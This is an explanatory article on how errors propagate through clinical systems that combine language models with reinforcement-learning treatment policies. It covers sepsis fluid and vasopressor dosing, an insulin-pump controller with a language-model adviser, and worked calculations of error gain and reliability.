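# Failure propagation and validation in clinical systems that combine language models with reinforcement learning policies

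## Treatment policies, language models and the ways they are joined

Some clinical decision systems combine a large language model with a treatment policy. The language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, may read a patient's notes, propose options or write explanations. The treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's condition to a treatment. Developers obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties which action to take in which situation. A clinical system is a hybrid when both parts affect the recommendation or its presentation.

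Much of the published work concerns how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) to give in sepsis, or how much insulin to give in type 1 diabetes. Most of these systems have run only on past records or in simulators. The language model and the policy can each fail alone, but joining them also lets an error in one affect the other's output. A misread note may change a dose, and a poor dose may reach the clinician with a persuasive explanation. How such errors spread depends on what each part computes and what passes between them.

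### One patient, reviewed every four hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. In septic shock, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment, in which clinicians aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight). If the shock persists, they add vasopressors. Clinicians still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors, and a single pressure target no longer seems right for every patient.

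Suppose a patient with pneumonia arrives in intensive care at 08:00 with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg and a raised lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The team gives a litre of fluid. At noon the pressure is 63 and the lactate has fallen a little, but the patient needs more oxygen, which may mean fluid is collecting in the lungs. The team can give more fluid, start the vasopressor norepinephrine, do both, or wait. Their choice will affect what they see at 16:00, but they may not know for weeks whether the patient will survive.

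Reinforcement learning puts this into a few terms. The *state*, $s_t$, is what the record holds about the patient at review $t$: vital signs, laboratory results, age, treatment so far. It is a partial view, because no record captures the whole of a patient's physiology. The *action*, $a_t$, is the treatment for the next four hours. The *reward*, $r_t$, is a number that scores what followed. A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The aim is a policy with a high expected discounted return:

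$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of reviews, and the expectation averages over the courses patients might follow under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 18 reviews over three days, a reward of 100 at the last review counts as $100\times0.99^{17}$, or about 84, at the first.

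The *action value* applies the same sum to one decision:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

The action value is the expected return if the patient is in state $s$, receives treatment $a$ now, and is treated under $\pi$ from then on. In the example, each option at noon, more fluid or norepinephrine, has its own action value, which includes later consequences such as worse breathing at midnight. A value-maximising policy picks the action with the highest estimated value.

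### Learning from past care

Researchers train hospital treatment policies offline, using a fixed set of records that show what clinicians did and what happened to the patients. The program never tests other treatments itself, because nobody can let it try out doses on septic patients the way a program learning a board game can try moves and lose thousands of times.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known early example, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They cut each patient's first days of sepsis into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables, and grouped similar steps into 750 states. From the training records they counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, then solved for the policy with the highest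 expected return. Each action paired one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For both, level 1 meant none, and the other four levels divided the non-zero doses in the records into quarters.

| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
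| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

This 5 by 5 grid gives 25 possible actions, and many later sepsis systems have kept it. It is coarse at high doses, where one litre and three litres of fluid in four hours are the same action. Later studies also tend to recompute the levels from their own records, so "level 4" can mean different doses in different systems.

The four-hour step is also coarse. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded this in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and called the step a first compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change.

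The AI Clinician's reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Komorowski and colleagues defended using 90-day survival by arguing that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen later survival. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) count only deaths before discharge from intensive care in the outcome-based reward they use for comparison. They argue that penalising a death 60 days after discharge could teach a policy that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Both positions are reasonable, and they can lead to different policies from the same records.

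On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians in the records gave. In a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. These comparisons all used past data. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

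### Why rare treatments have unreliable values

Records show the outcome of only the treatment that the patient received. The estimate of a treatment's action value is based on many outcomes if clinicians often gave that treatment to similar patients, but it is extrapolated from other patients or other doses if they seldom did.

Clinicians used the 25 actions in the grid very unevenly. In the records behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and no vasopressor about 85% of the time. The 20 actions that include a vasopressor therefore account for only about 15% of the choices.

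The AI Clinician's training set, for example, held 13,666 admissions averaging about 14 steps each, or roughly 197,000 steps. With 750 states and 25 actions, that is about ten examples per state-action pair on average. If vasopressor use was similar to the figure above, the pairs that include a vasopressor averaged about two examples each.

Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem and removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In their reply, they added that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence of caution, and it is some evidence, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

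Errors in estimated values do more harm when a policy picks the action with the highest estimate. If ten rarely used doses are each really worth 50 in some state, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 65 on average, and the policy will pick that dose. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) says that maximisation tends to favour the treatments that the records cannot verify. Many methods also compute the value of an action at 08:00 partly from the best estimated value at noon, so an overestimate at noon carries over to the estimate for 08:00.

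A common remedy is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the records do not support. *MORE-CLEAR* (2025), a sepsis system that reads clinical notes, builds on this method. Training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\text{the usual prediction error}$$

where $D$ is the set of records and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that stands for those outside it. The first term pushes down the values of unsupported actions, and the second pushes up the values of actions that clinicians took. If $\alpha$ is too small, the overestimates return. If it is large, the policy stays close to what clinicians already do, mistakes included.

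*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* also objects that the penalty restrains actions but not the patient states that follow from them. A series of individually familiar doses could still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover.

### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

Hospital notes contain much that a table of measurements leaves out, including the patient's history, how symptoms developed and how earlier treatment went. Even the structured parts of a record can be inconsistent. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in a single database. A language model can read such text without a hand-written rule for every variant.

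A language model also brings general medical knowledge, including treatment guidelines, to cases where the hospital's own records are limited. It can restate the case in clinical terms and give a reason for a dose, whereas a numerical policy returns a dose index, such as action 14 of 25, which gives clinicians little to examine if they want to know why.

A language model lacks a measured model of how a particular patient will respond to a particular dose. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use vasopressors as an example in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. A language model may encode that these drugs raise blood pressure but be unable to estimate how much a given dose will raise it in a given patient over the next few hours. A policy or simulator fitted to patient records does produce such an estimate, though it too infers it from other patients.

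Pei and colleagues warn that when the language model writes a justification together with the recommendation, readers may mistake the justification for evidence of benefit. The justification may be fluent without describing how the system arrived at the dose.

### What crosses the interface

Surveys of language models in reinforcement learning usually sort systems by the language model's role. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such schemes, one listing agent, planner and reward, and the other listing information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. For tracing errors, it is more useful to look at what crosses the interface, the point where one component's output becomes another's input, because errors must also cross it to pass from one component to the other.

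The language model may supply part of the **state**. In *MORE-CLEAR*, it summarises the notes from each four-hour interval and turns the summaries into vectors. The system merges these with 42 clinical variables, and a separate policy then picks one of the 25 dose combinations. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) also combines notes with measurements. It compares several versions of the state using the same learning algorithm, so any difference in results comes from the state.

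Some systems of this kind do not read notes. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to write short descriptions of the patient's severity, recent response and current risks, and uses a language model only to encode them. Because these descriptions come from the numerical record, they can make its content easier for the policy to use but cannot add facts missing from the record.

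The language model may supply the **reward**. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model score discharge summaries from 1 (death after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). They then trained a reward function to give higher totals to the stays with better scores. In *medR*, Xu and colleagues had a language model write candidate reward functions as computer code, then used statistical criteria to select one. In both systems, the language model is used only before the policy is deployed, and only a numerical policy would run at the bedside.

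The language model may supply **candidate actions**. In R-LLMC, a system by Pei and colleagues, a language model trained on clinicians' past choices assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions, and a separate numerical model picks among candidates drawn from those probabilities.

A language model may supply a **second opinion** on the dose, which a rule or a clinician compares with the policy's. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two conventional classifiers this way. If either classifier is confident enough that the patient needs fluid or a vasopressor, its answer overrides the learned policy. A language model could play the same role, and the rule for settling disagreements would then matter as much as the quality of either opinion.

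The language model may supply only the **rationale**, the text that gives a reason for the recommendation. In the system by Kumar and colleagues, the language model receives the patient's state, the treatment the system has already chosen and some retrieved medical knowledge, and writes a justification. This text cannot change the recommendation, but it can change whether a clinician follows it.

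Finally, the language model may be the **policy**. In SepsisAgent, by Wu, Yan and colleagues, the language model proposes doses, receives a simulator's predictions of how the patient would respond, and then chooses a treatment. Information flows mainly into the language model, the reverse of *MORE-CLEAR*.

One system can have several interfaces. R-LLMC also uses a second language model to write a rationale after the selection, so a single recommendation depends on language models in two places.

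### Where the category ends

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, but this alone does not make a system a hybrid. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model's way of picking that token. The same terms apply to the AI Clinician, but here there is no separate treatment policy that could pass errors to the language model or receive errors from it.

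A language model whose doses pass through a fixed safety rule also falls outside the category, because people wrote the rule and no policy learned it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an insulin controller in which a language model gives a dose and a fixed rule layer checks it before the pump acts. This controller does count as a hybrid, because its language model learned its doses by imitating a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The policy no longer runs, but its mistakes can still reach a patient through the training examples. Systems with language-model rewards count as hybrids for the same reason, though in them the language model is the part that no longer runs.

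SepsisAgent is harder to classify because its language model is also its treatment policy. It belongs with the hybrids because the model learned to choose doses for patients through reinforcement learning and uses predictions from a separately trained simulator to make its decisions. The interface to examine is between the language model and the simulator.

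## What failure propagation is, with a worked insulin example

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A *failure* occurs when a system delivers incorrect service, such as a wrong dose. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never lead to a failure.

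The recalled Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, which sends doses to an insulin pump, illustrates the terms fault, error and failure. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, versions distributed between April and December 2023 ignored a decimal point if it was the first character of a dose. This fault had no effect when users typed "0.2", but when someone typed ".2", the app registered 2 units (the error). If the user confirmed the dose without noticing, the pump delivered ten times the intended amount (the failure). An entry of ".20" could become 20 units, a hundred times too much. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths.

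The iPhone version had a similar fault. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) reports that the app failed to recognise a decimal comma on phones with certain regional settings, so 0.1 unit could become 1 unit. Neither fault involved a language model.

### Propagation and related terms

Propagation begins when an error leaves the component where it arose. Avižienis and colleagues describe component A passing a wrong output to component B, where the output acts as an external fault and causes new errors.

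Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call these new errors *propagated*. A *primary* error is one that a component makes by itself, whatever its input. They study self-driving cars, where a noisy camera image may cause the detection software to miss a vehicle. A bad image makes a miss more likely but does not guarantee one, and the miss alone does not show whether the image or the software caused it. A wrong vasopressor dose does not show which component caused it either. This is one reason testers use fault injection, where they put a known error into one component and watch the rest of the system.

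The table separates propagation from four related terms, each with an invented case from sepsis care.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | An error in one component changes another component's output | The language model reads a lactate of 2.1 mmol/L as 21, and the policy recommends more fluid |
| Common-cause failure | Two components go wrong for the same reason, and neither misleads the other | A blood sample carries the wrong patient's name, so the language model and the policy both recommend fluid |
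| Amplification | A small error causes a large change in treatment | The language model reads a lactate of 3.9 as 4.1, and the recommended fluid rises from 50 to 550 mL |
| Absorption | The error disappears before it affects treatment | The record shows a blood pressure of 63 instead of 62, and the recommended dose stays the same |
| Compounding over time | A wrong treatment changes the patient, which affects later decisions | Unneeded fluid at 08:00 worsens the patient's breathing, so the noon decision concerns a sicker patient even if every noon value is correct |

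Common-cause failure is the easiest of these to confuse with propagation. The International Organization for Standardization defines it as failures that result from a single event and are "not consequences of each other", as reproduced in the IADC drilling glossary entry *Common-Cause Failure*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes that common causes make redundancy less effective. With the mislabelled blood sample, a language model that checked the policy's dose would agree with it, and a clinician might take that agreement as confirmation. A check on what passes between the two components would find nothing wrong, because both received the error from the laboratory.

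Shared errors can do much more damage than isolated ones. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to groups of language-model agents answering general-knowledge questions together. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the false information, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that read the shared input received it. The experiment involved no patients or treatment policy, but a hybrid system whose components read the same patient record is vulnerable to the same kind of shared error.

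### The gain of an interface

The *gain* of an interface is the change in the final dose per unit of error that enters there. If $x$ is the correct value at the interface, $e$ is the error, and $d(\cdot)$ is the final dose that the system gives for a value, then

$$g=\frac{d(x+e)-d(x)}{e}$$

A gain of 0 means the error does not change the dose. If the value and the dose are in the same unit, a gain above 1 means the system amplifies the error, and a gain between 0 and 1 means the system reduces the error but does not eliminate it. If the units differ, as with lactate and fluid, interpreting the gain requires clinical judgment.

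The gain usually varies from patient to patient. In the amplification example above, an error of 0.2 mmol/L changes the dose by 500 mL, a gain of 2,500 mL per mmol/L. The same error at a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L might not change the dose. Tests on typical patients can therefore miss the values at which a small error changes the dose most. Some errors, such as a summary that omits heart failure, can't be measured as a number. Testers can instead measure how often the omission changes the dose, and by how much.

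When an error passes through several components in a row, their gains multiply, at least approximately. When it reaches the dose by more than one route, the contributions add. Yu, Lu and colleagues built a model of this kind for language-model agents. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements in the order the agents ran. The model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly from the initial error. Measuring each component can therefore help predict how the whole system behaves, if testers also record how the components connect.

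*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports another measure, an error amplification factor for groups of agents. It was 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system only pooled their outputs, and 4.4 when a coordinating agent checked their work. These figures count mistakes in the agents' working steps, so they are not rates of wrong final answers or wrong doses.

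### When component accuracies multiply

Suppose a language model extracts the right value from a note 95% of the time, and a treatment policy chooses an acceptable dose 95% of the time. Multiplying the two gives $0.95\times0.95=0.9025$, or about 90% for the whole system. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ for $N$ steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$. The paper states that this formula assumes the steps fail independently and the final answer is correct only if every step is correct.

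Without independence, the chance that both components are right is

$$1-0.05-0.05+P(\text{both wrong})=0.90+P(\text{both wrong})$$

The last term is between 0, if the two never fail on the same patient, and 0.05, if they always do. The system's reliability is therefore between 90% and 95%, and the 90.25% figure, which assumes independent failures, is near the bottom of that range.

Independence matters far more when one component checks the other, because a wrong dose then gets through only if both are wrong. That happens in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if they always fail together. Independence is doubtful when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when they were accurate or shared characteristics. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the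 same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The other assumption is that any error spoils the result. Let $p$ be the chance that a wrong extraction leads to a wrong dose. If the policy is right 95% of the time when its input is correct, the system's reliability is

$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times(1-p)$$

This equals 90.25% only when $p=1$. If the policy absorbs four out of five extraction errors, $p$ is 0.2 and reliability rises to 94.25%.

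The product can also be too high. Both components may pass their own tests while the connection between them is wrong, for example because one writes a dose in units and the other reads it as units per minute. The product also describes a single decision, not a whole hospital stay. A patient reviewed every four hours for three days has 18 reviews. If errors at each review were independent, only about 16% of patients would avoid every error ($0.9025^{18} \approx 0.16$). In practice the system may misread the same note at each review, in which case fewer patients would have errors, but those patients would have them repeatedly.

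Finally, a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose lower accuracy by the same amount. To tell them apart, one has to trace each error through to the resulting dose.

### An insulin controller with a language-model adviser

Insulin for type 1 diabetes is a convenient example because the treatment is a single number that a pump can adjust every few minutes. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The usual target is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

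*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, which Lops, Ramdan and colleagues presented at the European Control Conference in July 2026, describes a hybrid controller that sets an insulin pump's rate every three minutes. They trained its treatment policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The policy receives the current glucose, its recent trend, the time of day and the insulin on board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. The reward penalises glucose's distance from 120 mg/dL, with eight times the normal weight below 70 mg/dL and three times above 180 mg/dL.

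The adviser is Falcon-RW-1B, a small language model. It receives the current glucose, any carbohydrate the patient has announced and the time of day, but not the glucose trend or the insulin on board. It returns a dose in units (U), which the system spreads over 15 minutes.

Lops and colleagues trained the adviser on synthetic examples. For a glucose of $g$ mg/dL, the correct answer was $0.05(g-100)$ units plus random noise, with a minimum of zero. The formula includes neither carbohydrate nor time of day, so the model could not learn how to use either from these examples.

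A fusion rule combines the policy's rate, $a_{\text{RL}}$, with the adviser's, $a_{\text{LLM}}$, both in U/min:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{RL}} & \text{if }\sigma\le 0.01\text{ and }|a_{\text{RL}}-a_{\text{LLM}}|<0.01\\[2pt]0.4\,a_{\text{RL}}+0.6\,a_{\text{LLM}} & \text{if }\sigma\ge 0.05\\[2pt]0.5\,a_{\text{RL}}+0.5\,a_{\text{LLM}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's action distribution. A wide spread means the policy gives substantial probability to quite different rates. Lops and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty but acknowledge that $\sigma$ is not a formal estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

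The adviser's weight is therefore 0, 0.5 or 0.6, and is highest when the spread is wide. Lops and colleagues say the spread is typically wide after unannounced meals or when the sensor is noisy. The glucose trend and the insulin on board are especially useful after an unannounced meal, but the adviser receives neither. At 145 mg/dL, its training formula gives 2.25 U whether glucose is climbing after lunch or falling quickly with several units of insulin still to act.

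The zero weight also offers little protection, because it applies only when the two rates already agree to within 0.01 U/min and ignoring the adviser makes almost no difference. Lops and colleagues write that the policy mainly determines the action when its confidence is high, but if the policy's spread is narrow and the adviser disagrees, their equation still gives the adviser half the weight, even when the adviser is badly wrong.

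Fixed limits constrain the combined rate before it reaches the pump. They stop insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, cap the rate at 0.02 U/min from 90 up to 110, and allow up to 2 U/min at higher glucose levels. The rate may change by at most 0.03 U/min per three-minute step. After glucose has fallen below 70, a cap of 0.10 U/min applies for ten steps.

### Following a misplaced decimal point

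Suppose glucose is 145 mg/dL, the pump is running at the policy's chosen rate of 0.05 U/min, and the policy's spread is wide. The adviser should recommend 2.25 U, or 0.15 U/min over 15 minutes. Instead it writes 22.5 U, or 1.5 U/min. Lops and colleagues did not test this case, but their equations show what would happen.

The combined rate is

$$0.4\times0.05+0.6\times1.5=0.92\text{ U/min}$$

With the correct advice, the combined rate would have been $0.4\times0.05+0.6\times0.15=0.11$ U/min. An error of 1.35 U/min at the interface changed the combined rate by 0.81 U/min, a gain of 0.6. The fusion rule reduced the error, but the rate is still more than eight times what it should be.

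At 145 mg/dL the tight cap of 0.02 U/min does not apply, and 0.92 is below the 2 U/min maximum, so only the limit on changes in the rate affects the pump rate. The table shows the pump rate over the next 15 minutes, assuming glucose stays above 110 mg/dL and the policy keeps outputting 0.05 U/min.

| Minutes | Policy alone | Correct advice, with rate limit | Tenfold slip, no rate limit | Tenfold slip, with rate limit |
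|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3–6 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 6–9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 9–12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 12–15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| **Total insulin (U)** | **0.75** | **1.56** | **13.80** | **2.10** |

Adding the rate limit to the policy cuts the excess from 13.05 U to 1.35 U. Some of that excess would have occurred even with correct advice. The slip itself adds 12.15 U without the limit and 0.54 U with it. The adviser's training formula gives a dose of 12.15 U for a glucose of 343 mg/dL. The limit lowers the gain over these 15 minutes from 0.6 to about 0.03.

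The limit also slows the return to a safe rate. If the slip ends after 15 minutes, the pump is running at 0.20 U/min and takes five more steps to get back to 0.05. During those steps it delivers another 0.90 U above the policy's rate, which brings the total excess to 2.25 U. The published formula for the limit has no exception for emergencies. If the limit also applies when glucose drops below 90, the pump takes seven steps to go from 0.20 U/min to zero.

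A lasting error would be far more dangerous. The system allows the adviser only one correction an hour, which should keep a single error short. But if a software fault kept the wrong advice in force for a full hour, the rate would keep climbing, and the patient would receive 18.9 U more insulin than under the policy's rate, unless falling glucose triggered the lower limits first. Even if it did, the insulin already under the skin would keep lowering glucose.

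### Results in ten virtual adults

Lops and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. They used SimGlucose, an open-source version of a widely used model of type 1 diabetes, with ten virtual adults and twenty 24-hour scenarios. Each day had three meals that varied in time and size, and the glucose sensor was noisy. They ran three systems on the same scenarios, for 200 simulated days each: the hybrid, the policy with its safety limits but no adviser, and a conventional controller.

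On average, the hybrid did best. It kept glucose in range 86.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the policy alone and 59.2% for the conventional controller with the simulator's default settings. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.3% with the policy alone to 2.4% with the hybrid.

The results for individual adults vary much more. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the policy alone and the second is for the hybrid.

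| Virtual adult | Time in range (%) | Time below range (%) | Insulin per day (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 004 | 61.4 → 94.9 | 20.7 → 0.0 | 38.3 → 71.4 |
| 005 | 72.7 → 74.2 | 0.3 → 11.3 | 56.9 → 56.2 |
| 008 | 94.4 → 77.0 | 3.4 → 4.0 | 44.8 → 42.8 |
| Average of all ten | 71.8 → 86.0 | 5.3 → 2.4 | 50.6 → 56.9 |

Adult 005's time below range rose from about 4 minutes a day to about 2 hours 40 minutes. International targets from 2019, which *Time in range* reproduces, call for less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL for most people with diabetes, and adult 005 spent nearly three times that. This adult's time in range hardly changed, because the hybrid also halved the time above range. It replaced high readings with low ones, which are more immediately dangerous.

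In adult 008 the policy alone had worked very well. Adding the adviser raised the time above range from 2.3% to 19.1%.

Adult 004 also accounts for about 70% of the average fall in time below range. Among the other nine, the average fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%.

Lops and colleagues caution that the hybrid delivered more insulin than the policy alone, so part of the gain in time in range may come from the larger amount rather than from combining the two components. (They report an average of 49.6 U for the policy alone, but their figures for the ten adults average 50.6 U.) The three adults whose time in range improved most, 004, 006 and 009, all received more insulin under the hybrid.

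The total amount of insulin cannot explain the result for adult 005, whose total fell slightly while low glucose readings became more frequent. The timing of the doses must have mattered. An adviser with no information about insulin on board might recommend more while earlier doses are still acting. This is a plausible cause, but the trial did not test it.

Two further comparisons would help. One would replace the language model with the formula it learned from, to test whether the model adds anything beyond the formula. The other would deliberately feed the system wrong advice. Lops and colleagues checked the safety limits and found that they almost always changed the dose in the intended direction, and that about nine in ten or more activations were beneficial. However, that check covered the policy's unsafe tendencies and does not show how well the limits would contain a tenfold error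 in the language model's advice.

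## Errors that pass from the language model into the treatment policy

In the insulin example, the language model produced a wrong number that went almost directly into the dose. In many sepsis hybrids, the language model acts earlier, shaping the description of the patient that the policy receives or the reward that the policy learned from. After an error there, the policy still works as designed, but it uses an inaccurate description of the patient or optimizes for the wrong goal.

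### Errors in the patient's state

A policy returns a treatment for whatever state it receives. If a lactate value is wrong, the AI Clinician can assign the patient to the wrong one of its 750 states and then recommend the treatment for that state. A neural network policy also calculates its recommendation from the wrong value. In both cases, the output includes no sign of the error.

The table gives four invented examples for a policy that chooses fluid and vasopressor doses.

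| Error | What the record contains | What reaches the policy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | Severe heart failure in the history | No heart failure | More fluid than the heart can handle |
| Stale value | Yesterday's lactate of 4.2 mmol/L, copied into today's note | A current lactate of 4.2, when it is now 1.9 | Treatment for poor circulation that has resolved |
| Wrong unit | A lactate of 18 mg/dL, which equals 2.0 mmol/L | A lactate of 18 mmol/L | Treatment for extreme shock |
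| Invented finding | No mention of bleeding | "Active bleeding" | Whatever seemed to work for past patients who bled |

An error matters only if it is relevant to something the policy controls. A missed penicillin allergy should make little difference if the policy chooses only fluids and vasopressors, but it could be fatal if the policy chooses antibiotics.

Unit errors are hard to catch when the wrong number is possible. A lactate wrongly recorded as 18 mmol/L would pass a simple range check because such values, though rare, do occur. Impossible numbers can also do harm if the software corrects them silently. Tan and colleagues clipped values outside plausible ranges when preparing their training data. If a bedside system did the same, a normal creatinine of 88 µmol/L misread as 88 mg/dL would be changed to the highest plausible value, and the policy's input would indicate severe kidney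 failure.

Stale values are common because clinicians copy text from earlier notes. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* cites a 2022 study of about 2.3 million inpatient notes, in which 42% of notes used copy-paste and 19% of the content was copied. For numerical records, Tan and colleagues give their policy the time since each variable was last measured, which copied text lacks, so the policy can learn to discount old readings.

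### How MORE-CLEAR encodes notes

*MORE-CLEAR* uses Gemma-3-27B to summarise notes under six headings, including patient history, key findings and treatments. A second language model, which does not change during training, turns each summary into a vector.

The system treats the patient's first note separately because it usually explains why the patient came to hospital and what other illnesses they have. The system uses this note's vector in every later decision, and a learned gate sets its weight relative to the latest note. An attention mechanism then combines the text with the laboratory results and vital signs, so that each affects how the system weights the other.

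In this design, one misreading can affect many decisions. Each patient's record covers 72 hours, or 18 decisions, so if the first summary omits heart failure, the omission can affect all 18. A later note may mention the condition, but the gate receives no signal that the first summary was wrong.

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, suggest that the policy depends on how it receives the notes. The main measure was OPERA, a score that combines several estimates of a policy's value from past records. Carrying the first note forward, rather than using only the notes from the current interval, raised the score from 2.6 to 3.3 on MIMIC-III and from 3.3 to 3.8 on MIMIC-IV, both public datasets. Other estimators gave weaker support, and one showed almost no difference on MIMIC-III. In a separate ablation, the attention mechanism accounted for most of the improvement,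 while the gate helped on MIMIC-III but hardly at all on records from a hospital in Seoul.

Policies trained on summaries also scored higher than policies trained on raw notes. This is a reason to summarise, but the scores do not measure how many facts the summaries got wrong. Summaries could omit an important illness for one patient in fifty and still raise the average score. None of these ablations tested whether adding a known error to a note changed the dose.

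### True but irrelevant text can also change a treatment

The study of note redundancy comes closer to tracing a single piece of text to a decision. Its policies choose ventilator settings, and its text encoder is ClinicalBERT, a much smaller language model than the one that writes the summaries in *MORE-CLEAR*. Adding raw notes to the measurements gave no consistent benefit, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero under three of the four estimators. But separating repeated text from new text improved the estimates.

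For one patient, four policies agreed with the clinician at one review. At the next, a nursing note added that surgery was planned, a transfusion was possible and clotting was abnormal, while the patient's breathing remained stable. The clinician and three of the policies kept the ventilator settings unchanged, but the policy that read raw notes changed its action from 412 to 512. If the digits stand for the levels of the three ventilator settings, which fits the settings in the note, this change would have increased the size of each breath from about 7 to 8 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight.

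The note was accurate. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* attributes the change to new information in the note that had little to do with ventilation. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case, and nobody tested it by removing those sentences and rerunning the policy.

*ClinSDT* also suggests that text can matter a great deal. It encodes short descriptions that fixed rules generate from measurements. Wu and colleagues estimated how far a standard severity score would fall over ten four-hour steps. The estimated fall was 8.75 points with all three descriptions and 1.53 with none. Removing just one description gave 0.84 to 1.37, worse than removing all three. Incomplete text may therefore do more harm than no text, but a separate forecasting model scored each version, so the forecasters may explain part of the difference.

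The rules in *ClinSDT* also use thresholds, so a small error in a measurement near a threshold can change a description from, say, "stable" to "high risk". The policy then receives a different description as well as a slightly different number.

### When bedside impressions and measurements disagree

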